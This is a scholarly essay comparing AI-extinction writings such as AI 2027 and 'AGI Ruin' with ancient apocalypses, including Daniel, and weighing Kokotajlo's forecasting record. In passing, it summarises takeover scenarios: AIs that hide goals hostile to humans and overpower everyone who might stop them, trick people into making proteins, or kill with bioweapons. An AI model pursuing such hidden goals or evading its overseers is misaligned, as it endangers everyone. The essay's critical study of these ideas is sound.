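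A reviewer for Inference Magazine questioned *AI 2027* in a very different way. The reviewer agrees that AI is on track to match the best software engineers, but doubts that this would speed up research as much as the scenario claims. In the story, a company runs 200,000 copies of a superhuman coder, and research goes five times faster. The reviewer divides the computing power that the scenario sets aside for experiments by the number of copies, which gives each copy the equivalent of about 25 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Researchers in AI companies already have more ideas than chips to test them on, so extra coders would spend much of their time waiting. The reviewer estimates a speed-up of between 20% and threefold.

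The reviewer may be wrong, but could make this criticism without trusting Kokotajlo or having any experience like his. The *AI 2027* team wanted such criticism and offered prizes for the best alternative scenarios. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, a post on his blog, Scott Alexander praises the scenario's "ability to show receipts" and hopes that people will give specific reasons for disagreeing. Yudkowsky and Soares's book is open to the same treatment. A reviewer in Lawfare concludes that their thesis remains unproven because it depends on three questions they don't settle:

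- how hard it is to give an AI the intended goals
- whether an AI with the wrong goals would actually defeat humanity
- what happens before anyone builds the first superhuman system.

Most readers will never do the arithmetic, and many who believe *AI 2027* probably do so because Kokotajlo worked at OpenAI and has forecast well before. People also take their doctor's word about a scan they can't read. Neither the doctor nor the forecaster is a seer if another competent person could look at the same evidence and find a mistake.

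The comparison with a seer works better when a text gives readers little to check, as with the statement and Coxon's thread. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, complains that Coxon provided no emails, screenshots or specific examples. She also cites Puck News correspondent Ian Krietzberg, who said that Coxon had not revealed any non-public information about the companies' practices.

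Even so, other people could confirm or deny what he said about his colleagues. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, reports that two of them publicly confirmed parts of it. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that people there do believe AI could kill all humans, and he put the chance above 10% within the next decade. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, added that the more senior employees are more worried. Their statements support Coxon's account of what people in the companies believe, but they are much weaker evidence that the belief is true, since all three men come from the same circle and have presumably heard the same arguments.

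### Testaments and oracles

Of the forms Collins excluded, the one most like Coxon's thread is the testament, a dying patriarch's farewell speech. Coxon was about to leave, and he warned the people he was leaving behind, asking researchers whether they wanted to start training a superintelligent system "without a rigorous understanding of its mind". Like Moses speaking to Joshua, he did not cite an angel as his source.

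Coxon's departure also makes his words somewhat more credible, as approaching death does for a patriarch, because a dying man has little reason to flatter anyone. Coxon made a similar point about money in an interview for Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026). He had left two months before any of his equity would have vested, so he said he no longer had "anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation".

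The fit is still loose. A patriarch speaks at the end of a long life, and the real author is usually a much later writer using his name. Coxon was 27 and leaving a job, and he wrote under his own name to people of his own generation. He posted the thread on a Tuesday, and by Wednesday night, according to Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse*, he was on CNN explaining his fears to Anderson Cooper.

Coxon's thread is also one of several public resignations over AI safety. Griffin, in *That terrifying future threat posed by AI?*, reports that Mrinank Sharma warned that the world is in peril when he resigned. A scholar who collected these resignations could probably list their recurring features, as Collins's group did for apocalypses. These would include the years of service, the colleagues' private views and the appeal to those who stay.

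The one-sentence statement looks a little like an oracle because its signatories make a pronouncement with no go-between and no story. But they speak as scientists and executives, whereas the Sibyl has authority because a god speaks through her. They also recommend a priority without predicting anything. "AGI Ruin" does contain predictions, but Yudkowsky argues for them across forty numbered points, while an oracle relies on inspiration.

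### A letter from a posthuman

Nick Bostrom's *Letter from Utopia* (2008), a much more hopeful text, comes closer to the definition than any of these. Bostrom, a philosopher, later wrote *Superintelligence*, one of the best-known books on the dangers of AI. In the letter, he imagines a message to present-day humans from a posthuman, a being that has developed out of humanity and far surpassed it. It begins "Dear Human" and is signed "Your Possible Future Self".

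The posthuman has read all our libraries "in the blink of an eye" and writes on behalf of everyone alive in its time. It wants to describe its happiness but finds human language hopeless for this, and compares words like "bliss" to arrows shot at the moon. It then urges humans to transform themselves by defeating disease and ageing, expanding their minds beyond those of any human genius, and increasing their capacity for well-being. If life is good, the posthuman writes, any death before the heat death of the universe comes too early.

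Much of this matches the features that Collins's group charted. A being far above the human level tells a human about a better existence. The message is written, like the heavenly books that some seers read. Bostrom has the human ask how to find Utopia and how long the journey takes, and then object that pursuing utopias has been a dangerous folly. The posthuman answers each time, much as an angel answers a seer. It also gives the human direct moral advice, which is rare even in ancient apocalypses.

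But the letter has no narrative frame. Bostrom doesn't say how it reached the present from the future, who opened it or how they reacted. Collins's group rejected the *Apocalypse of Thomas* for a similar gap. Miah (2007), in *Letter to Utopia, v1.0*, answered an early version with a letter that begins "Dear Posthumanity". He jokes that his comments might reduce his correspondents' chances of ever existing. His reply gives Bostrom's letter a named human recipient who reacts to it, but in a separate text by another author.

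The posthuman is also only a substitute for an angel. It insists that its existence "breaks no law of nature" and that humans can reach its condition gradually, through technology. *In the Medieval Middle* (2007), a blog by scholars of medieval literature, reads the letter-writer as further along the human path rather than beyond the human. The posthuman knows less than an angel would, since it can offer "no timetable or roadmap". It also doesn't exist yet and begs its readers to help bring it into existence, whereas the angel in Daniel 7 is already standing by the throne.

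The hopeful text is closer, perhaps because Bostrom's letter-writer lives in Utopia and can testify to it. If AI kills everyone, no human is left to write back, so a warning about extinction has to come from somebody who has not seen it.

The verdicts on the three elements are as follows.

| Text | Narrative frame | Otherworldly mediator | Human recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* | Substitution (account of the drafting) | No match | No match |
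| *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* | No match | No match | No match |
| "AGI Ruin" | No match | No match | No match |
| One-sentence statement | No match | No match | No match |
| Coxon's thread | Substitution (his time inside the companies) | Substitution (senior colleagues) | Substitution (Coxon) |
| *Letter from Utopia* | No match | Substitution (the posthuman) | Literal match |

*AI 2027* doesn't match the definition's recipient because its writers worked out the forecast themselves. Coxon heard something from colleagues in conversation, so he is only a substitute for a seer. His three substitutions are weak. If the definition of a mediator included humans, most investigative journalism would qualify.

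### Alexander's lecture on Revelation

Scott Alexander, who helped write *AI 2027*, has used the Book of Revelation to forecast AI, but as a joke. In a talk at Manifest, a forecasting conference in Berkeley, he proposed matching every symbol in Revelation with a person or institution in the Bay Area AI industry. He published the talk on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, as *My Antichrist Lecture* (2025).

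Alexander matches the Beast's seven heads to Anthropic's seven co-founders. He links its ten horns to "decacorn", investors' term for a company worth more than $10 billion, which he translates as "ten-horned". Revelation also puts names of blasphemy on the heads, so he uses far-fetched etymology to find a blasphemous meaning in each founder's name. He then supposes that 1% of people have such names and calculates the odds of seven in a row by chance as one in a hundred trillion. The arithmetic is correct, but the result is worthless because he could have found a blasphemous meaning in any name.

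Alexander acknowledges the flaw in this method at the start. He lists earlier readers who found their own enemies in the prophecy, from a tenth-century bishop who accused Pope John XV to Americans who suspected Saddam Hussein or Barack Obama. He says they all overestimated the importance of their own time. Then he announces that his own generation might be the exception, because if AI really is about to transform everything, this is the climax of history. He is teasing his audience of forecasters as well as the Bible-readers, and presumably himself.

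The genre attracted parody in antiquity too. Collins mentions the satirist Lucian, who parodied journeys to the other world. Alexander parodies the people who interpret such books and has no vision of his own to report, so his lecture is not an apocalypse either. The lecture is poor evidence that *AI 2027* borrows from Revelation, but it does show that Alexander, one of the co-authors, was well aware of the comparison and found it funny. It also imitates the secrecy of the ancient books. Daniel's angel tells him to seal his words until the time of the end, and Alexander put the Whore of Babylon, Armageddon and the New Jerusalem behind a paywall as "secret teachings".

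## Past history told as prophecy, and dated AI forecasts

Of the five texts tested here, only *AI 2027* sets out a long series of events in order. In Daniel 11 an angel similarly predicts several centuries of politics, but most of those events had already happened when the author wrote. This is *ex eventu* ("after the event") prophecy. Collins explains that it connects the past with predictions about the end. If the disguised history covers the whole course of events, readers can also infer that the end is near, because nearly everything on the list has already happened.

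The 1979 definition doesn't require any of this. Only two of the six types include a review of history, and one of those types is very rare. Such reviews also appear in oracles, including some Greek and Roman ones. The comparison with *AI 2027* is still useful because history disguised as prophecy gives readers a reason to believe the rest of the book, and a forecaster's track record can do the same.

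### The predictions in Daniel 11

The angel speaks to Daniel in the reign of Cyrus of Persia, in the 530s BCE. He mentions a few more Persian kings and then a warrior king, clearly Alexander the Great, whose empire breaks into four. The rest of the chapter follows the "king of the south" and the "king of the north", its titles for the Ptolemaic rulers of Egypt and the Seleucid rulers of Syria.

The angel gives no names, but historians can identify almost everyone. A southern princess marries the northern king and loses her position, like Berenice, who married Antiochus II in about 252 BCE and died in the feud that followed. A later northern king attacks the coastlands until a foreign commander stops him, as the Romans stopped Antiochus III in 190 BCE.

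The next 25 of the chapter's 45 verses describe a "contemptible person," Antiochus IV, the king who suppressed Jewish worship. He invades Egypt twice. Ships from the west turn him back the second time, which matches a Roman ultimatum of 168 BCE. He then ends the daily sacrifice in Jerusalem and sets up an "abomination" in the temple, as Antiochus did in 167.

From verse 40, where the angel describes the "time of the end", the account stops matching history. The angel predicts that the king will conquer Egypt, camp between the sea and the holy mountain, and die there with nobody to help him. But Antiochus never invaded Egypt again. He went east on campaign and died in Persia late in 164 BCE.

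Scholars date the book from this break. The author knew that Antiochus had desecrated the temple but did not know how he died, so he probably finished between 167 and 164 BCE. The philosopher Porphyry made this argument in the third century CE. His book is lost, but Jerome reported the argument in order to answer it. Jerome thought the last verses were about the Antichrist, and some conservative Christians still defend a sixth-century BCE date in a similar way. On their reading the prediction has not failed, but the angel has to switch from Antiochus to a king of the distant future without saying so.

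The level of detail also points to a late author. The angel skips most of the Persian kings and says more and more as he approaches the 160s, as one would expect from a writer who knew recent history best.

The first readers presumably didn't know this. Someone in Jerusalem in 165 BCE who believed Daniel had written the book could compare more than three centuries of predictions with events and find them right. Given that mistaken belief, it would have been sensible to trust the next predictions too, that the persecutor would soon fall and the dead would rise. The angel's order to keep the book sealed until the end explained why nobody had heard of it before.

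### Kokotajlo's forecast of 2021

In August 2021, more than a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT, Kokotajlo published "What 2026 Looks Like", an essay that tells a story about AI for each year from 2022 to 2026. Scott Alexander wrote on Astral Codex Ten that a reader who missed the date could take it for a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history". The essay is the reverse of *ex eventu* prophecy such as Daniel 11, which presents past events as a forecast.

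An outsider graded the first three years in *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025), with these results.

| Year predicted | Right | Partly right or ambiguous | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| Total | 19 | 9 | 7 |

The grader was most impressed by specific claims that few people could have made in 2021. One was that the largest training run of 2024 would take about 5 × 10²⁵ operations. A commenter pointed out that xAI's Grok-2 used about 3 × 10²⁵. The worst misses were the predictions that interest in chatbots would level off in 2024 and that new factories would end the chip shortage.

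The informal grading took about an hour and relied mostly on intuition. The grader changed several scores after hearing from Eli Lifland, who worked with Kokotajlo on *AI 2027*. The grader had the impression that Kokotajlo did better on technical claims than on claims about effects on society.

Kokotajlo reviewed the essay with the editor Clara Collier, who describes its accuracy as frightening. In *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, Collier (2026) credits him with foreseeing that companies would soon earn back their training costs and that the United States and China would fight over chips. He expected that fight in 2024, but it began in 2022. He also expected developers to shift their focus from model size to letting models work for longer in "bureaucracies", his term for groups of AIs that check and delegate to one another. Developers now call these agent frameworks.

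His largest error was predicting that AI propaganda and censorship would become so effective that American liberals and conservatives would have separate internet technology by 2026. He told Collier that he was probably wrong about this, though he thinks the real effect is hard to measure. He also expected companies to develop agents by training language models on games such as Diplomacy, but they used coding, mathematics and web research instead. Some of his predictions were too cautious. He expected hundreds of millions of people to talk regularly to chatbots in 2026, and he now puts the number in the billions.

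### *AI 2027* against events

Most of the grading of *AI 2027* so far comes from its own authors. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the scenario's quantitative predictions with what happened and estimated that progress was running at about 65% of the predicted speed. They thought most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule.

Individual predictions varied widely around the average. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the scenario's $18 billion. But its valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025, while the scenario had companies reaching that level in June. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repairs, the scenario predicted a score of 85% by the middle of 2025, but the best real score was 74.5%. Lifland and Kokotajlo also found an error in a graph they had published with the scenario. Progress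 on the length of coding tasks that AI can complete almost exactly matched the curve they had meant to draw, but was only 66% as fast as the one they drew.

They raised the overall figure to about 75% in July. In their August *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) put it at 70–90%, depending on the measures and how they combined them. The figure may have risen partly because they stopped counting older predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores, where SWE-bench had been one of the clearest misses.

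In the same post they judged the scenario's section for early 2026, on the automation of coding, to be very accurate. In the next section, the Chinese government wakes up to the importance of AI, merges the country's AI projects and puts enormous effort into getting chips. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* concedes that this does not seem to have happened, although the scenario's estimate that China's models would be about six months behind was roughly right.

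### How the dates moved

Kokotajlo's forecast dates for AGI have moved a long way, both earlier and later. According to AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, a forecast he made in 2018 implied a median of about 2070, meaning an even chance that AGI would exist by then. His median had moved to 2030 by the end of 2020 and to 2027 by the end of 2022. Lifland's moved more slowly, from 2060 in 2021 to 2032 in December 2024.

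The table gives their medians from just before publication onward. The milestone changes partway down, so dates before and after the change are not directly comparable. AGI here means an AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all mental work. An automated coder, a lesser milestone, is an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI to write code.

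| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | AGI | 2027 | 2032 |
| February 2025 | AGI | 2028 | 2032 |
| April 2025 (*AI 2027* published) | AGI | 2028 | 2031 |
| July 2025 | AGI | 2028 | 2033 |
| August 2025 | AGI | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | AGI | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | AGI | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 (before: late 2029) | Earlier by a similar amount |
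| August 2026 | Automated coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Probably during 2027 | Probably during 2027 |

The April change comes from AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). The November one comes from *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), in which Lifland, Halstead and colleagues responded to a report by METR, an organization that measures what AI systems can do. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the increase. Lifland and colleagues calculated from this that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which would put this speedup five months ahead of the scenario. If nobody deliberately slows down, all of them now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best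 human team without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

This is a large change to base mainly on one report, and METR would not have been surprised if Anthropic's true overall speed-up were anywhere from 1.3 to 3. In August the team had rated a closely related measure, how much AI speeds up software research, as far behind the scenario. Either the situation changed very quickly or this quantity is hard to measure, or probably both.

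The title *AI 2027* has predictably caused a lot of confusion about these dates, since readers remember a year in a title. When Kokotajlo's median moved to 2030, the Guardian ran the headline "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity". AI Futures Project objected that such reports compared the single most likely year in the old forecast with the median of the new one. The median is later whenever a forecast allows for long delays. Kokotajlo's earlier statements support the objection. He had publicly given 2028 as his median two months before the scenario's publication, and in May 2025 he told Douthat the same thing, joking that the extra year was "really good news". The objection could still look like an excuse, particularly because he and his colleagues added a note about it to the scenario's website only in November 2025.

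### Disguised history and open forecasts compared

The most basic difference is when the predictions were written. Daniel 11 impresses readers only if they believe that a man in the sixth century BCE wrote it. Kokotajlo published both forecasts under his own name, and others read and discussed them before the events. The story in *AI 2027* begins after its publication date, so it does not present past events as predictions. On the scale used for the six elements, the track record would be at most a match by substitution, since real forecasts replace disguised history.

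The errors also follow a different pattern. Daniel 11 becomes more detailed up to 167 BCE and then suddenly goes wrong, because the author had reached his own time. The outsider who graded Kokotajlo's essay found that 78% of its predictions for 2022 were fully right, 50% of those for 2023 and 44% of those for 2024. Three years and one grader are not much evidence, but the accuracy of honest forecasts normally declines gradually. Kokotajlo's seven clear mistakes make the record more credible, whereas an unbroken run of successes over three centuries is a reason to check when the text was written.

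The angel is also certain. He reads from a "book of truth" and tells Daniel that "what is determined shall be done". The August forecasts, by contrast, include ranges. Lifland and colleagues report that Kokotajlo gave a 10% chance of an automated coder by January 2027 and a 90% chance by April 2030. Lifland gave a 90% chance by October 2070.

A story can't show this uncertainty, because only one thing can happen in each month. In the AXRP podcast episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland explained that the team chose what they thought most likely for the main developments, then filled in details they knew were individually unlikely. The Inference Magazine reviewer points out how much the story leaves out. For one skill an AI would need before it could replace the best programmers, Lifland's 80% range ran from two weeks to 18 months, and for another from one month to four years. Someone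 who reads only the story gets a date for each step and may come away more certain than the team is.

The numbers put some readers off for the opposite reason. In *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, a blog post about the November update, Wennerberg (2026) complains that these "prophets" sound too calm. Wennerberg thinks most people who saw a real chance of extinction within a year would be frantic, not making charts. In the Book of Daniel, the seer does show distress, collapsing when the angel appears.

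Ancient writers revised their predictions without admitting it. Daniel 12 promises the end 1,290 days after the sacrifice stops, and the next verse blesses those who wait for 1,335. Some scholars think the longer figure was added after the first 1,290 days had passed and the end had not come. In 4 Ezra, written under Roman rule, Ezra learns that the eagle in his vision, which stands for Rome, is Daniel's fourth kingdom, and that Daniel never heard this explanation. This keeps the prophecy true by changing its meaning. Lifland and colleagues, by contrast, write openly that their model was wrong. Even its most aggressive version, Kokotajlo's, had given less than a 4% chance to the speed-up that METR's figures imply.

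A forecaster who keeps revising can still avoid ever being wrong, and critics of failed doomsday dates often suspect forecasters of doing this. Published ranges make it harder. If there is no automated coder by the spring of 2030, Kokotajlo will have done badly by his own standard. But since August, the team's forecasts have applied only to a world in which companies go as fast as technology allows, so nobody will be able to grade them if governments impose a pause.

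### From a good record to the end of the world

Despite these differences, readers of Daniel and of *AI 2027* can make the same inference, trusting the writer about an end nobody has seen because the writer was right about events they can check. Kokotajlo and colleagues encourage this inference when they list "previous forecasting successes" among the grounds for the scenario, and Alexander introduces the scenario with the story of the 2021 essay. Even the Inference Magazine reviewer, who finds the scenario's ideas "millenarian" and suspects the team of reasoning backwards from the singularity, calls the earlier forecast "shockingly accurate" and accepts it as a qualification.

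The inference is reasonable for near-term questions. Kokotajlo uses it himself in the August update, where the method is to write a detailed story, wait, measure how fast real events are following it, and adjust the forecast. At 75% of the scenario's speed, the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027, and at 60%, in early 2028. This assumes that the rest of the story will unfold in the same way, only more slowly.

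That assumption is much weaker for extinction. Most of the graded numbers are test scores, revenue, valuations and computing power, which were all following trends when Kokotajlo and his colleagues wrote. The "race" ending also requires AIs to acquire goals that conflict with human survival, hide them, and overpower everyone who might stop them. A correct revenue forecast is no evidence for any of these steps. On AXRP, Lifland gave the AI's goals as an example of something very hard to predict, and said the team made itself choose a specific answer anyway.

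The record does have some bearing on the danger. If powerful AI arrives as early as Kokotajlo expects, researchers will have less time to make it safe. He also predicted in 2021 that safety researchers would build artificial situations in which AIs could benefit from treachery, and that people would argue about what the confusing results meant. Collier says this happened a lot in 2025. This successful prediction is more relevant to extinction than one about revenue, but it concerns how people study AI, not what a superintelligence would do.

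Kokotajlo's forecasts have been less reliable on politics than on technology, and the "race" ending depends heavily on politics. He told Douthat that governments would keep giving AI systems more freedom partly because each side would fear falling behind the other. In the scenario, that contest becomes urgent when China concentrates its AI industry in mid-2026, a prediction its authors now grade as a miss.

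## Whether a superintelligence counts as a supernatural being

Kokotajlo's example of a president who takes advice from superintelligences left open whether a machine could be an otherworldly being. The 1979 definition requires such a being and, as its last element, a supernatural world. Collins requires this world to exist already, to have angels or demons active in it, and to lie beyond what humans can reach "by natural means".

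Daniel 10 meets all three conditions. An angel tells Daniel that the heavenly prince of Persia delayed him for three weeks, until Michael came to help. Angels are fighting while kings fight on earth, and Daniel could not have learned this from a spy or traveller.

### How the AI texts describe superintelligence

In *The Problem*, Bensinger and colleagues describe superintelligence as something that runs on hardware. They note that transistors can switch at least ten million times faster than neurons can fire. The width of the birth canal limited the growth of the human brain, but engineers can sometimes give an AI ten times the computing power by connecting ten times as many chips. *The Problem* asks readers to imagine, as a minimum, a small nation of brilliant scientists who work around the clock at ten thousand times human speed, getting through about two hundred years of thinking every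 week. These scientists would still have to wait for some experiments to finish.

This machine's goals would be alien because engineers "grow" an AI through a training process whose results they don't fully understand, so it may end up pursuing something nobody chose. It need not hate people to destroy them. Bensinger and colleagues compare humanity to the crabgrass on a construction site, and they warn that waste heat from a superintelligence's engineering projects could make the earth uninhabitable within months.

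The tested texts are similar where they give any detail. In "AGI Ruin", Yudkowsky's example is an AI that emails DNA sequences to commercial laboratories and tricks someone into mixing the proteins that come back. Consensus-1, in *AI 2027*, needs biological weapons and drones to kill people. Coxon expects systems that can "hack anything", an ability that human hackers have to a lesser degree. The Center for AI Safety's statement contains no description. Yudkowsky came closest to describing another world in *Time* in March 2023, when he told readers to picture "an entire alien civilization" thinking at millions of times human speed, though even this civilization starts out confined to computers.

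### Who calls it a god or a demon

Much of the religious language about AI comes from critics. In a talk summarized in Boing Boing's *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?* (2026), the web developer Maciej Cegłowski calls the fear of superintelligence "Religion 2.0", with a God that people build for themselves. In *The AI Apocalypse*, an essay for the Social Science Research Council, Thelot (2026) describes the superintelligence that "doomers" fear as "quasi-magical" and as a "godlike machine". He also casts it as the Antichrist, because it deceives people and pretends to be good. These are critics' descriptions of other people's beliefs, so they are weak evidence of what those people wrote.

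Some AI enthusiasts describe AI as a god. The MIT Press Reader's *Silicon Valley’s Obsession With AI Looks a Lot Like Religion* quotes Anthony Levandowski, an engineer who founded a church devoted to AI. He looks forward to things that can see everything, be everywhere and know everything, which "normally you would call God". According to Epstein's *Tech Agnostic*, technology leaders have also predicted a "magic intelligence in the sky". But Levandowski hopes for guidance from his machine god, so his remarks are not extinction writing.

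Some people who warn about AI do use such images. Kedmey (2014), in *Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence is like summoning the demon*, reports that Musk compared AI developers to the man in the story with the pentagram and the holy water, who is sure he can control the demon. Bensinger and colleagues use the same image, but they label it a "literary trope" and use it to explain the technical problem that training may fail to give an AI the intended goal. Their most demonic line is probably that if you build an artificial superintelligence (ASI), you don't have it, "rather, the ASI has you". In context, this line is about ownership, since a country that builds an ordinary weapon can use it against its rivals, whereas a country that builds a superintelligence loses control of it.

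Roko's Basilisk also comes from LessWrong, the forum where Yudkowsky posted "AGI Ruin". It is an imagined AI that punishes everyone who knew it was possible and failed to help create it. The Basilisk is much more like a god of judgment than Consensus-1 or Sable is, because how it treats people depends on what they did. Beth Singler, who studies religion and AI, told Farsight that people in these circles look for analogies to match the "tremendous and awesome power" they are speculating about. She added that in Europe and North America, the idea of AI as a god draws heavily on Protestant Christianity.

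*The tyranny of the god scenario* (Wulfsohn, 2018) gives the name "god scenario" to the sudden arrival of a machine with complete power over humanity. Wulfsohn, who worked with AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, put the scenario's probability well below 50%, yet it dominated his thinking. It terrified him, but he was also "tremendously excited" by the thought of something so intelligent. He came to regard this as a bias and got over it partly by studying less dramatic possibilities. One reader replied that most people working on the risk did not believe in an extreme version of the scenario, and that those who did were mostly associated with MIRI. The reply is relevant here because MIRI's co-founder wrote or co-wrote two of the five texts.

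Wulfsohn's confession supports the critics on psychology, since it shows that people can respond to the idea of a superintelligence much as others respond to a god, even when they describe it in terms of chips and training. But the genre's definition concerns what a text contains, so critics who read these texts as religious must also argue that something in them takes the place of the other world.

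### The physical world and the digital world

One such argument starts from Lorenzo DiTommaso's view that an apocalyptic worldview involves two realities, the mundane and the transcendent. For AI, Isbrücker (2024) suggests in *There’s a Basilisk in the Bathwater*, these can be read as the physical and the digital. The two finally merge in the Singularity, a common name for the time when machine intelligence overtakes human intelligence.

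This argument is better than it may sound. Superintelligence lies in the future, but the digital world already affects what people read and buy. Nobody can walk around in it, and even engineers can't follow much of what happens inside a large AI model. Isbrücker cites research on social media users who feel that a recommendation algorithm knows things about them that they don't know themselves. On this reading, the AIs in *AI 2027* are inhabitants of the other world who come to dominate ours. The dead also enter that world, in a sense, when robots scan their brains and store the copies.

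The digital world, however, is part of the physical one. A technician can walk into a data centre and unplug a server. Collins does allow seers to visit "remote regions" as well as heaven and hell, and the ends of the earth in 1 Enoch are presumably on the same earth as everything else. But Enoch needs angels to take him there, while the technician needs no supernatural help. What happens inside an AI model is hard to understand but not out of reach, since researchers can copy every number in the model and experiment on the copy.

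Isbrücker doesn't believe in the separation either, and presents it as a way of imagining AI that hides the minerals, energy and human labour behind the machines. Isbrücker concludes that AI is a tool made by a small group of people. In *Mechanical Theosis*, Phillips makes a similar point in religious terms, comparing AI to the idols that the prophet Isaiah mocked as mere wood and stone, since computer code can't run without materials from the ground.

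The physical/digital argument also fits some writers on AI better than others. Isbrücker's main examples are transhumanists, who want to use technology to overcome the limits of the human body and who see the digital world as a place to go. Some hope to upload their minds, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil expects intelligence to spread until the universe "wakes up".

Yudkowsky and Soares's argument depends on there being no boundary between the digital and physical worlds. *Resources for Chapter 6*, on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, lists questions that the chapter answers, including "How can AI threaten us when it's stuck inside a computer?" A reader who asks this treats the digital world as a separate place. If it were separate, nothing a superintelligence did there could kill anyone.

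### Minds beyond human understanding

A different argument depends on the being's abilities, regardless of where it is. An angel matters to Daniel because it knows and can do things that no human can. By definition, the same would be true of a superintelligence, and the people dealing with it might be unable to tell it from an angel. *Any sufficiently advanced intelligence* (2023), an essay on the website of the Mormon transhumanist Lincoln Cannon, builds on the science fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke's rule that any sufficiently advanced technology is indistinguishable from magic. It suggests that the powers people ascribe to God could come from very advanced technology.

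Chess gives some idea of how large the gap could be. *The Problem* uses the program Stockfish as its example, and *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses AlphaZero, which DeepMind revealed in 2017. The essay predicts, with enough confidence to bet life savings on it, that AlphaZero would win a hundred games before all the world's grandmasters, working together, won one. It calls AlphaZero "godlike" in this sense, but does so under the heading "superintelligence is not omnipotence".

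Not everyone accepts the step from intelligence to power. Cegłowski jokes that Stephen Hawking, for all his brilliance, couldn't have talked a cat into a carrier. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, give a more rigorous reason for doubt. They assume a superintelligence with unlimited computing power that still has to obey the laws of physics, and ask how far ahead it could predict a chaotic system such as the weather. In such a system, a small initial error *e* grows exponentially, roughly as *e* × 2^(*t*/*d*), where *t* is the time elapsed and *d* is the time the error takes to double. The forecast becomes useless when the error reaches some limit *L*, which happens at

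*t* = *d* × log₂(*L*/*e*).

Better measurements therefore extend a forecast very little. If the error doubles every day, measuring a thousand times more precisely adds about ten days, and a million times more precisely adds about twenty. Quantum effects also prevent anyone from reducing the error to zero. Heninger and Johnson think parts of human behaviour are probably unpredictable too, which would make people harder for a superintelligence to manipulate. The angel in Daniel 11, by contrast, foretells centuries of dynastic politics.

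This is a good argument against treating a superintelligence as God, but a weaker one against treating it as an angel, because a being can be supernatural without being all-powerful or all-knowing. In Daniel, an angel is delayed for three weeks, and in 4 Ezra, the angel Uriel admits that he doesn't know whether Ezra will live to see the signs of the end.

A superintelligence is not literally a supernatural being, because its powers come from engineering. Clarke's rule supports this conclusion, since under it an apparent miracle may turn out to be engineering. An observer who took the machine for an angel would be wrong, and the AI texts tell their readers from the start that it is a machine. *Superstition in Retreat*, a chapter of an online book by Luke Muehlhauser, a former director of MIRI, describes how people gave up magical explanations of disease for germs and viruses, and names intelligence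 as one of the subjects where magical thinking survives. The extinction argument depends on rejecting that thinking, because engineers could not expect to build more intelligence by adding chips if it were a gift from another world.

A superintelligence could still match by substitution, and how well it matches depends partly on a question Wulfsohn raised in the comments on his post. A superintelligence might have concepts that humans could never grasp, just as a dog will never understand mathematics. Or it might only think faster and remember more, so that humans could eventually follow everything it did. Wulfsohn says nobody can know yet which is true. The first kind of superintelligence would be much closer to an angel, whose knowledge is entirely beyond human reach. Bensinger and colleagues expect "qualitatively better thoughts" from a superintelligence, but their argument doesn't depend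 on this. In their example, a nation of very fast scientists is already dangerous enough, even though none of them is cleverer than a brilliant human.

### A being that people could decide not to build

Superintelligence is an odd fit for the category of supernatural being because people could prevent it from existing, which nobody in an ancient apocalypse could do to the angels. Bensinger and colleagues want governments to stop superintelligence before anyone builds it. They propose an "off switch", a system for shutting down advanced AI projects. Governments would track the relevant chips, confine the work to a limited number of monitored sites, and agree in advance who could order a shutdown.

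Musk's image of a man summoning a demon with a pentagram suggests a reply. The man could also have chosen not to summon it, yet people still consider the demon supernatural, so human choice is not enough to settle the matter. But the demon already existed somewhere else, while a superintelligence does not exist until engineers build it.

This difference rules out a literal match, since Collins requires the other world to exist when the seer learns about it. *Precedents for the Unprecedented*, an essay published on LessWrong in January 2026, begins by conceding that superintelligence "has never existed". An author who believed in a hidden world of superintelligences would not need to concede this. The essay then lists thirteen ways superintelligence could go wrong and tries to make each more believable by pairing it with something that has already happened.

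If engineers build a superintelligence, the concession will be out of date. But the machine will still sit in a building and run on electricity, whereas engineers could not build the other world described in the Book of Daniel.

In Collins's scheme, a future superintelligence fits better among the events of the end than in the heavenly world. The nearest equivalent in Daniel 7 may be the fourth beast, which devours the earth. The beast stands for a kingdom, which is a human creation, as a superintelligence would be. Thelot compares superintelligence to the Antichrist, which also places it among the events of the end.

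### An asteroid, a virus and the Martians

Substituting a term in the definition is informative only if some texts still fail to meet the definition. For example, an astronomer's warning that an asteroid will destroy all human life is not an apocalypse under any ordinary reading of the definition, and neither is a biologist's warning that an engineered virus could do the same.

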